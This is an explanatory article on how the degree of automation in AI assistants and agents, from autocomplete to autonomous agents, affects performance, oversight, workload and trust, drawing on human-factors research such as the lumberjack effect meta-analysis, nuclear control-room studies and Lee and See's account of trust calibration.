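# How the degree of automation in an AI assistant affects trust, engagement and over-reliance

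## What a degree of automation is

An AI assistant is a computer program that helps a person with tasks such as writing, programming or answering questions. Most current assistants run on a large language model, which generates text from patterns in its training data. An assistant's degree of automation is how much of a task it does. This depends on which stages of the task it covers and how independently it acts in each. Some assistants suggest the next word. The most automated, called agents, plan and carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files or running commands, and return finished work.

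Research on automation predates language models. For decades, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied what happens when autopilots, plant controllers and decision aids take over work that people used to do. Automation usually saves effort, but it also turns a person who does a job into one who supervises it. That change can affect whether people trust the system, whether they notice its mistakes, how demanding they find the work, how much the result feels like their own and which skills they keep. Testing any of these effects requires a way to tell whether one system is more automated than another, which is not straightforward.

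Consider a worker in a shop's customer-service office. A customer ordered two lamps at $46 each, one arrived broken, and the customer has written to complain. The shop owes $46. The worker might answer with any of five assistants:

- Version A completes words as the worker types.
- Version B suggests the next sentence.
- Version C suggests whole paragraphs.
- Version D drafts the entire reply, which the worker can read, change and send.
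- Version E looks up the order, writes the reply and sends it.

Suppose the assistant wrongly gives the refund as $92, the price of both lamps, in a fluent sentence with no warning. With A, the figure appears while the worker is writing about the refund, and it enters the reply only if the worker accepts it. With D, it appears in a finished letter that the worker may study, skim or send unread. With E, it reaches the customer before anyone in the shop has seen it. The mistake is the same in all three cases, but the worker's part in producing it and chance to stop it differ.

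### Levels and stages

The best-known scale of automation came out of work on underwater vehicles. In the 1970s deep diving was dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do a diver's job unaided. Engineers turned to teleoperators, vehicles with arms and sensors that a person controls from a distance, and had to settle how much of the control to give to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, laid out the possibilities in a table that runs over three pages. Later writers usually reprint it in a condensed form with ten levels:

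1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
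8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The list describes one decision at a time and combines several questions in one number. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the person must do to allow or stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns afterwards. Version D of the complaint assistant belongs at about level 4, since it proposes one reply and leaves the sending to the worker. Whatever the quality of its letters, version E belongs somewhere between levels 7 and 10, depending on whether the worker gets to see what it has sent.

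The 1978 scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five autonomy levels for AI in programming and maps them to ranges on that scale.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the task at which the machine helps. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, a monitor that flags an abnormal reading helps acquire information, and software that combines symptoms into a diagnosis helps analyse it. A program that recommends a treatment helps choose an action, and an infusion pump carries out the treatment. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital could leave diagnosis entirely to software and the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor.

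A system therefore has a profile, with a level for each stage. The profiles of versions B, D and E look roughly like this:

| Stage | B: suggests sentences | D: drafts the reply | E: looks up, writes, sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: takes in the complaint and the text so far | Low: takes in the complaint | High: finds the order and the shop's refund rules |
| Analysing it | Low: infers what the next sentence could cover | Medium: infers what the customer wants and what the reply must cover | High: works out what the shop owes |
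| Choosing an action | Low: offers one sentence at a time | Medium: proposes a whole reply, refund included, for the worker to approve | High: settles the reply and the refund alone |
| Carrying it out | None: the worker sends | None: the worker sends | High: sends the reply |

The entries are rough judgements, which are harder to make for a language model than for an autopilot. In a cockpit, one device displays the altitude and another moves the control surfaces, so an observer can see which stage a machine has taken over. A draft reply combines analysis and choice. The figure of $92 is both a conclusion about what the shop owes and a decision to promise that amount. A worker who reads the draft sees the decision but not the steps that led to it.

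### Ranking one system above another

Human-factors researchers use such profiles to rank systems when comparing results across experiments. They assume that, other things being equal, both a higher level within a stage and automation of a later stage count as more automation, and therefore that combining higher levels with more automated stages also counts as more.

One system is more automated than another if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Writing the table's none, low, medium and high as 0 to 3 gives B the profile (1, 1, 1, 0), D the profile (1, 2, 2, 0) and E the profile (3, 3, 3, 3). D is more automated than B because it matches B at two stages and exceeds it at the other two. E exceeds D at every stage. The postulate about later stages also ranks two systems that each automate a single stage at the same level, one early and one late. This matters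 little in practice, since systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too.

Some pairs of systems can't be ranked. A lookup tool might find the order, read the refund rules and display "refund due: $46", then leave the worker to write the letter on a blank page. Its profile is (3, 3, 0, 0). It does far more of the finding and analysing than D, but none of the choosing. Ranking the two would require knowing how much automated analysis equals how much automated choice, and nobody has a scale for adding such amounts. The postulates don't rank two systems when one automates an earlier stage at a higher level and the other automates a later stage at a lower level.

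The degree of automation is an ordinal quantity, like finishing places in a race. We can say that system E is more automated than system D, but not that it is twice as automated, or that the step from B to C is as large as the step from D to E. Ranks also can't be compared between experiments. The second most automated system in a study of pilots may do much more, or much less, than the second most automated system in a study of plant operators.

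These limits restrict what the older evidence can settle. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments on these postulates found that more automation helps while the system works and hurts when it fails, but none of the experiments compared a pair like the lookup tool and version D. Such pairs are common among AI assistants. One example is a search assistant that reads fifty documents and summarises them, paired with a writing assistant that drafts from the user's own notes.

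### Length, initiative and approval in AI assistants

The only visible change from A to B to C is that the suggestion gets longer. This looks like an increase in automation, but length is not part of the postulates. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), written for the US Air Force, helps explain what length stands for. It treats automation as a subordinate to whom a supervisor delegates, and considers a system more automated if any of three things increases: the breadth of the task the supervisor hands over, the subordinate's authority to act without approval, or the resources the subordinate controls. For example, a traveller hands over a broader task by asking an assistant for a trip to Los Angeles on Monday without specifying the flight, the website, the car and the hotel. Raising the assistant's spending limit from $100 to $5,000 gives it control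 of more resources.

On this account, a longer suggestion means more automation only if it contains more decisions. A paragraph about the broken lamp usually contains several, such as whether to apologise, whether to ask for a photograph and how much to refund. The most important decision takes up only the figure "$92". Three hundred words of standard returns policy may contain no decisions at all. Experiments that vary the length of AI suggestions therefore vary the breadth of the delegated task only indirectly, and by an amount that depends on the text.

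Initiative is separate from autonomy, and the person and the system can each have one without the other. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviews 172 papers on people and AI systems that create things together. It splits control into autonomy (freedom to choose one's creative actions), initiative (contributing without waiting for a prompt) and authority (the power to make decisions and direct the process). In one of its examples, a drawing program takes the initiative by proposing ideas unasked, but the artist keeps autonomy because they can accept, change or ignore each one. In another, the user takes the initiative by giving a storytelling program a theme, and the program then has the autonomy because it writes the whole story without letting the user adjust it.

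The same is true in the customer-service office, where Version B could display a sentence whenever the worker pauses, or only when the worker presses a key. Both designs have the same stage profile, but they interrupt the worker differently, and the worker may well react differently to them. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) therefore isolates the timing of help as a separate variable. An experiment that compares unrequested sentences with drafts on request changes both the initiative and the degree of automation, so any difference in its results could come from either.

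Whether the assistant needs approval can vary while everything else stays fixed. If the worker must press a button before version E's reply goes out, version E still finds the order, computes the refund and writes the letter. Miller distinguishes seven grades of authority. With full authority, the subordinate acts and need not report. In the next three grades down, it must report what it did, accept being overridden, or wait for approval. Below those, it only recommends a course of action, or only watches and comments on the supervisor's own work. In the lowest grade, nothing is delegated. Parts of one task can have different grades. For example, a shop could let version E look up orders with full authority, require approval for any refund and ask only for a report on the letter's wording.

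Commercial products bundle these features. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, compared GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions while the programmer works, with OpenHands, an agent that edits files, runs commands and corrects its own output. They sorted a range of such tools by which actions the AI performs alone, which require a person's approval and which the tool lacks. The agents do more in almost every respect, but they have no autocomplete, because their makers regard it as too limited. Moving from the copilot to the agent therefore broadens the delegated task, changes the approvals and the AI's initiative, and removes autocomplete, all at the same time. Such a comparison is informative about the products, but it is much weaker evidence about which difference produced the result.

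### Scales of agent autonomy

AI agents have led researchers to propose new scales of automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It names five levels after the role left to the user, and illustrates them all with the same agent, tools and request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

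At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms when a browser opens, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and offers code completions during the data analysis. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant and the agent leads. The user answers the agent's questions, comments on its findings and can pause it, but may be unable to edit its output or take control.

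At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when it needs a password or approval for a consequential action. The user can list in advance which actions need approval. At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent does everything, and the user has a log to read and an emergency off-switch. Levels 3 and 4 differ slightly in how the agent consults the user. For example, before writing its final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

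The model and tools stay the same throughout the example, so it supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

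Their proposal for measuring autonomy is harder to reconcile with this separation. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds user involvement round by round until the agent succeeds, and the involvement it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round either because it lacks the ability to finish alone or because its developers built it to stop and ask, and the result does not distinguish between the two.

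The complaint assistants also fit the scale imperfectly. With Version B, the worker is clearly an operator. With Version E, the worker is an approver if the shop requires a signature on refunds and an observer otherwise. Version D writes the whole reply unaided, as an agent at level 3 or above would, but the worker can rewrite every word of it, a right that Feng and colleagues associate with levels 1 and 2. Like the ten levels of 1978, the five levels combine several things that usually, but not always, change together.

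The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents the levels of Feng and colleagues alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. Feng and colleagues label the user's role, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3, while Morris and colleagues label the AI's role and use the same two labels in the opposite order. The scales also differ in substance, since Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as capabilities advance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale based on the user's role to sort the agents that organisations build for themselves by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels.

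### Can automation and human control both be high?

On most of these scales, the person has less control as the machine does more. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this assumption in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the ten levels of 1978 led people to think along a single line from human control to computer automation, and notes that Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took them. He instead treats automation and human control as separate axes, and argues that good design can often achieve high levels of both.

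The two axes give four regions. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers have high automation and low control because they must act before a person could. Playing the piano and riding a bicycle have high control and low automation because the point is to do them oneself. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Shneiderman focuses on the remaining region, high on both axes, which suits complex and poorly understood tasks. One example is a surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places.

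A system can have too much automation or too much human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not describe and pilots were not trained to override. Excessive human control lets people make fatal mistakes that a simple safeguard would prevent. One such safeguard is the interlock that blocks a jet's reverse thrust until sensors show that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent overview, repeats both warnings and calls the two problems over-automation and over-control.

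The objection is right about whole tasks but less convincing about single decisions, because delegation, Miller argues, brings a benefit only if the subordinate receives some authority to decide. The surgeon and the robot can both have a large part in an operation because the surgeon chooses where to cut while the robot refines the movement. Likewise, a complaint assistant could find the order and write the letter while the worker types in the refund. Automation would then be high over most of the task and the worker would have high control over the amount, but the system would do nothing to decide that amount. The interlock is another example, since it makes flying safer by taking one decision away from the pilot.

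Part of the objection still stands. Control includes the ability to see what a system is doing, interrupt it and undo what it has done, and designers can add all of these without making the system do less. Suppose version E held each reply for ten minutes and showed the worker a one-line summary that included the refund. It would do the same work as before, but the worker could veto the reply. Sheridan and Verplank put this arrangement at level 6, and Miller calls it override. Miller warns that a person may not be able to step in quickly enough, and that stepping in may cause its own problems. A veto gives the worker no real control if they have no time to use it or no reason to think of using it. The design of a system therefore doesn't show how much control people exercise in practice, which has to be measured in experiments.

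An older distinction is between sharing control, where person and machine work on the same task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands the task to the other. Drivers share control when they and a motor turn the steering wheel together, and they trade it when they switch on a system that drives until it returns control to them. The choice between the two is still contested, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents it as a debate. Versions A to C resemble sharing, while E is clearly trading.

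### How experiments compare degrees of automation

To test whether version D makes workers miss more errors than version B, for example, a researcher can give each participant one version and compare the groups. This between-subjects design prevents experience with one version from affecting behaviour with the other, but the groups have to be large because people differ so much in care, speed and skill. In a within-subjects design, every participant uses both versions, and the researcher compares each person's results across the two. This requires fewer people, but using the first version may change how they use the second, because they have learned the task, grown tired or become suspicious after catching a mistake. Randomising the order spreads these effects evenly across the versions but doesn't remove them.

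Chen and colleagues combined the two designs. In April and May 2025, each of 20 students solved programming problems with both Copilot and OpenHands, in random order, with 40 minutes for each. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, but the type (researching and analysing data, adding a feature or fixing a bug) varied between students. Random order could not correct for the students' prior experience, since all of them used Copilot at least once a week and none had ever used a coding agent. The underlying models also differed, because students could choose among several in Copilot's chat, while OpenHands always ran on the same one.

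Many experiments rely on seeded errors, which are mistakes the researcher plants in the system's output. A researcher could put the $92 into the same letter for every participant and count how many let it through. Real errors would be more natural, but they are unpredictable, differ between participants and may escape the researcher too. If seeded errors are frequent, participants learn to expect them, and the experiment no longer resembles work with a mostly reliable assistant. If each participant sees only one, the researcher gets a single yes or no per person. With 40 people in each of two groups and about half of them catching the error, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, so a study this small can easily miss an effect of practical importance.

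Researchers usually measure mental workload, the mental effort a task demands, with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that participants fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, they also make 15 pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two factors contributed more to their workload, and these choices weight the average. Many researchers skip the comparisons and report the plain mean. The score reflects how demanding the work felt, so a low score doesn't show whether a worker checked the assistant's output. A worker who sends version D's letter after a glance may report a very low workload, and so may one who checks the refund against the order but is spared the tedious typing.

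## Performance when the automation works and when it fails

Many human-factors researchers expect a highly automated system to beat a less automated one while it works, and to do more damage when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, sets out the argument in steps. It rests on four premises:

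1. While the automation works, more of it improves results and lowers the user's workload.
2. Automation sometimes fails. It may break down, or it may do something the user did not expect.
3. The more a system does, the less its user knows about the current state of the task and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness.
4. A user with less situation awareness notices a failure later or misunderstands it, and so responds worse.

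Few people dispute the first two, since organisations rarely keep automation that doesn't help and no automation is perfect. The argument depends mostly on the third. People look less often at a process that runs well without them, and they can use the effort they save to attend to something else. They also remember what they have worked out or chosen themselves better than what they have only watched, which psychologists call the generation effect. A worker who types "$46" has had to find out what one lamp cost, unlike a worker who reads "$92" in a finished draft. But awareness could instead rise with automation if users put their spare attention into watching the task more closely.

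Wickens illustrates the hypothesis with an experiment on a simulated robotic arm, which participants had to steer past hazards to a target using three camera views. The researchers compared manual control, manual control with an orange line on the screen marking the correct path, and an autopilot that followed the line. Participants practised for several hours with faultless automation and then completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the hazard alarm also failed. The autopilot had given the best speed and accuracy until then, but gave the worst results on the seventh trial. The orange line alone gave part of the benefit and did very little harm when it was wrong. However, the design favours a large effect, because a single failure after a long perfect run comes when people are least suspicious.

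### What eighteen experiments show together

The main evidence for the hypothesis is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues summarised and defended the meta-analysis in a 2020 paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis.

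Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated, with unaided work at 0, and then ranked the results. Two systems received different ranks for their results if the experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them, and tied ranks otherwise.

For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of systems and asks whether the more automated one also had the higher result. Tau is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair disagrees, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. Ties reduce it. In an experiment with three systems, where the most automated one beat the other two and those two did not differ, tau is 0.816. The researchers averaged these values across experiments:

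| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in that direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only the routine benefit would then stay below the usual threshold of .05. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. It can be 1 both for an experiment in which automation halved the errors and for one in which it reduced them by 5%.

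Results varied considerably between individual experiments. Routine performance improved with automation in twelve of sixteen, stayed the same in three and got worse in one. Workload fell in six, rose steeply in two and did not change in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four. Some of the results showing no change may be due to small samples, because the method counts a difference as a tie when the experiment was too small to confirm it.

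To find conditions that made the trade-off stronger, the researchers then looked at six experiments in which the less automated system only helped people understand the situation, while the more automated one also helped choose or carry out an action. The average tau in these experiments was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a system takes over the choice of action, and they suggested the generation effect as the reason. The autopilot takes over in this way, whereas the orange line only helps people understand the situation.

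This is the most useful idea in the meta-analysis for a designer, but it rests on little data. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and the same three researchers ran both. Still, the boundary offers an alternative to the older recommendation that a medium level of automation is best. The meta-analysis found no sign of a level up to which automation brings benefits without drawbacks. It recommended that people keep some part in deciding and acting where failures matter.

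### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how operators run industrial plants, doubt that these averages apply to professionals doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Two of the four gave military personnel tasks at least partly outside their expertise, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance for the pilots, worsened it in one of the military experiments and made no difference in the other two experiments. None of the three that measured situation awareness found that more automation affected it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the averages may be useful for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they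 object to extending them to power plants.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also doubt that anyone can rank realistic work by its degree of automation. A nuclear plant has interlocks, controllers, protection systems and automatic sequences, many of them active at once. Their paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes an attempt to score six simulator scenarios based on how many of these devices acted, how long they acted and how often operators did their work manually. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula.

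Jamieson and Skraaning published a direct test of the hypothesis a year later, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and eight licensed crews. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure system, which the researchers set to four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. During the test, one relief valve stuck open. Later disturbances made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crew had to close a second valve to stop the plant from losing coolant.

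More automation did not reduce workload or make the crews worse at dealing with the valve. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. In an earlier experiment in another simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. That experiment was a weaker test because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and could ignore the procedure system.

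Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the stuck valve belonged to the plant, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew handle a stuck valve better. Testing the hypothesis would require the aid itself to stop or recommend a wrong step. The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because the open valve also prevented the automated procedure from moving to its next step. Researchers still disagree about what counts as an automation failure, and Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would extend the term to breakdowns across a whole system of people and machines. Even so, the aid never gave the crews bad advice, which is the failure that matters most for AI assistants.

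The second objection is about the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The objection seems right, and it weakens the most surprising result. The more common method is to pause the simulation and ask about current values, which interrupts the crew. In their response, *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) noted that the meta-analysis had itself included many kinds of indirect measures of awareness.

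Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' opinions deserved more weight. The crews reported that it was harder to keep track of the procedure as automation increased. This trend was statistically clear and fits the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted it because performance had not changed, and the ratings could reflect unfamiliarity with a new system. But experienced operators may sense a risk that a few short scenarios cannot reveal.

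The fourth objection was that eight crews may be too few to detect a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size) to 94%. They again found no effect on response time or task performance. They had no comparable answer to the last objection, that the experiment did not measure routine performance and so covered only one side of the trade-off in the lumberjack hypothesis.

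The simulator study is good evidence that a more automated aid need not leave experts helpless when the equipment around it breaks. It doesn't show whether experts cope worse when a more automated aid is itself wrong. Settling that would take an experiment with professional crews, several degrees of automation, errors by the aid and a check on the crews' awareness during the task. Accidents that Wickens cites, such as the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash near San Francisco, show that professionals do lose track of automated systems. But accident reports leave out the flights on which the same automation prevented trouble, so they cannot show whether the danger grows with the degree of automation.

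### When more automation is worth the risk

Even if the lumberjack hypothesis is true, a highly automated system can be the better choice if failures are rare enough for its benefits in routine use to outweigh them. In the customer-service office, suppose staff using version B, which suggests sentences, spend 10 minutes on an ordinary complaint and 30 minutes if the assistant makes a mistake, including the time to correct it. With version D, which drafts the whole reply, they spend 4 minutes on an ordinary complaint but 100 minutes if the assistant makes a mistake, because more mistakes reach the customer.

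Let *p* be the share of complaints in which the assistant makes a mistake, and assume that it is the same for both versions. The average costs are:

- Version B: 10(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 10 + 20*p*
- Version D: 4(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 4 + 96*p*

The two versions take the same time when 6 = 76*p*, or when mistakes occur in about 7.9% of complaints. If mistakes occur in 5% of complaints, version D takes 8.8 minutes and the other version takes 11. At 10%, version D takes longer, at 13.6 minutes compared with 12.

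In general, the break-even rate is *s* / (*s* + *e*), where *s* is the time that the more automated version saves on an ordinary case and *e* is the extra time it costs when something goes wrong. Small changes in either can move the threshold a long way:

| Version D's costs | Saving (*s*) | Extra loss (*e*) | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 routine, 100 failure | 6 | 70 | 7.9% |
| 8 routine, 100 failure | 2 | 70 | 2.8% |
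| 4 routine, 50 failure | 6 | 20 | 23.1% |
| 4 routine, 200 failure | 6 | 170 | 3.4% |
| 4 routine, 10,000 failure | 6 | 9,970 | 0.06% |

The bottom row is closer to a cockpit or a power plant, where a system that almost never fails can still be too automated. The numbers for such a table cannot be taken from the meta-analysis, because tau indicates the direction of an effect but not its size.

The time a failure takes up also depends on how often the user catches it. Suppose a mistake in version D's draft takes up 20 minutes if the worker catches it and 120 if nobody does. If workers catch one in five, the average is the 100 minutes assumed above. If they caught three in five, the average would fall to 60 minutes and the break-even rate would rise to 16.7%. But careful reading adds time to every letter, including the correct ones. With two extra minutes per letter, the break-even rate would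 be 11.1%. With six, version D would save no time on ordinary complaints and would be the worse choice at any error rate.

The two versions may also differ in how often they make mistakes. If version B errs in 5% of complaints, it takes an average of 11 minutes per complaint, and version D still takes less time on average as long as version D's error rate is below 7.3%.

### When the failure is a plausible wrong answer

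In the meta-analysis, "return to manual work" meant that the automation had broken down completely and the person had to take over. A language model seldom fails like that. When it fails, it typically gives a fluent but wrong answer, such as the $92 refund, and the worker doesn't take over because nothing indicates a need to. The figure of −.337 therefore describes a situation that users of AI assistants rarely face. The figure for situation awareness is more relevant, since the researchers counted following wrong advice without noticing as a loss of awareness. The robotic-arm experiment is closer still, because the autopilot kept working smoothly with the wrong coordinates.

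Missing advice and incorrect advice may need different explanations. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) treated them as separate kinds of first failure. They linked missing advice to complacency, or too little monitoring, and incorrect advice to automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence.

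AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients on a scale from 1 to 10. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, the nurses did 53% to 67% better than without AI, but when the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The system never broke down, and the nurses made every rating themselves. Both the benefit and the harm were smaller for nurses who saw only annotations on the case, without a prediction. This fits the lumberjack hypothesis if annotations count as less automation than a prediction.

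The premise about routine benefits also holds for language models, with some exceptions. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes users who have moved from producing work to evaluating it, often with little context, and who can be overloaded by deciphering output and looking for errors. For these users, the routine saving *s* may be small or negative.

The premise about awareness applies more to some kinds of assistant than to others. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's altitude may have seconds to recover. A worker reading version D's draft can open the order and check the price at any time, and the complaint about the lamps will not have changed. Lost awareness is therefore easier to repair in the office, provided that the worker sees a reason to look. Supervising an agent is more like running a plant or flying an aircraft, because files and records change while the agent works,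 and a user who looks up after twenty minutes has to reconstruct what happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the older argument to agents, citing studies in which sustained use of AI reduced people's vigilance and their ability to recognise abnormalities. Those findings support the premise in general, but they show a decline over time and do not compare two degrees of automation.

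The boundary between analysing information and choosing an action is also harder to apply. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, argue that generative AI falls outside the conditions of the older research, which tested trained operators on narrowly defined tasks. They leave open whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes form with generative AI. The difference in training is smaller than it sounds, since most of the "operators" in the meta-analysis were students with a few hours of practice. The narrowness of the tasks seems to matter more. Someone who has steered a robotic arm for several hours knows what a normal path looks like, but a person who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar tax rule may not be able to recognise a wrong answer.

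Pak and colleagues also point out that generative AI automates all four stages at once. Few chatbot users get the equivalent of the orange line, help with understanding the problem that leaves the decision to them. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke suspect that designers often set out to support a person's analysis but unintentionally build a system that replaces it.

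## Trust and how well it matches reliability

Whether version D saves the shop time depends on how often it is wrong. The worker who uses it never sees that rate and has only an impression, formed from earlier letters, colleagues' remarks and the way the assistant presents itself. A widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology, sociology and studies of industrial operators. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that a system, or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something.

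Trust differs from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. If version D gets 95% of refunds right, it does so whatever the worker thinks of it. Trust also differs from reliance, which is behaviour, such as sending the draft. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the system. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of relying. Lee and See object that defining trust in these ways confuses its effect with the effects of workload, time pressure and self-confidence, which also influence what people do.

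A manager who infers trust from the number of drafts workers accept can misjudge them. One worker thinks that version D is careless with refunds, but sends its drafts anyway because there are forty complaints to answer by five o'clock. Another thinks its letters are excellent, but writes every reply by hand because writing to customers is the part of the job she likes. The manager would probably choose the wrong remedy for both. A more accurate assistant would not change what the second worker does, and the first needs more time as much as a better assistant.

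Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: performance (what the system does and has done so far), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the user is applying it to that end). A worker might trust version D because its last fifty refunds were right, because she knows how it arrives at the amount, or because the shop commissioned it for exactly these complaints. Trust based on only one of these is more fragile. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it before they had seen it work. Users of a language model are in a similar position, since they know what the product is for but few can judge its process.

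### Calibration and discrimination between tasks

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust, in Lee and See's usage, falls short of it. A person can judge a system's average accuracy correctly and still misjudge its accuracy on each type of task. Suppose half of the shop's complaints concern late deliveries, where version D is right 98% of the time, and half concern refunds, where it is right 82% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A worker who expects 90% accuracy on every letter is right about the average but trusts the refund letters too much and the delivery letters too little.

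Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. A worker who expects 91% accuracy on deliveries and 89% on refunds has noticed that refunds are riskier, but her expectations differ by only 2 points while the assistant's actual accuracy differs by 16. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time, such as an update that makes the assistant better or worse.

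It is hard to measure how well trust matches reliability, because a trust rating of 4 out of 5 and an accuracy of 90% are on different scales. Some researchers therefore ask people to estimate the system's accuracy as a percentage, although strictly speaking this measures a belief about accuracy, not trust. Others ask people whether a particular output is correct and compare their answers with the facts.

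### How trust changes with experience

Much of what is known about how trust grows and declines comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could leave its pumps to automatic controllers or operate them by hand. Trust gradually fell when a controller developed a fault and recovered after the fault had gone. If a fault persisted, trust declined until participants understood it and learned to work around it.

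As Lee and See report, a first-order differential equation describes this pattern well. In its simplest form,

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is the person's present trust, T* is the level at which it would settle if the system went on performing as it does now, and τ is a time constant. Trust moves fastest just after a change and then more and more slowly. If a fault lowers the settling level from 80 to 40, for example, trust will still be at about 55 after a time τ. A model of this kind, with its built-in inertia, accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

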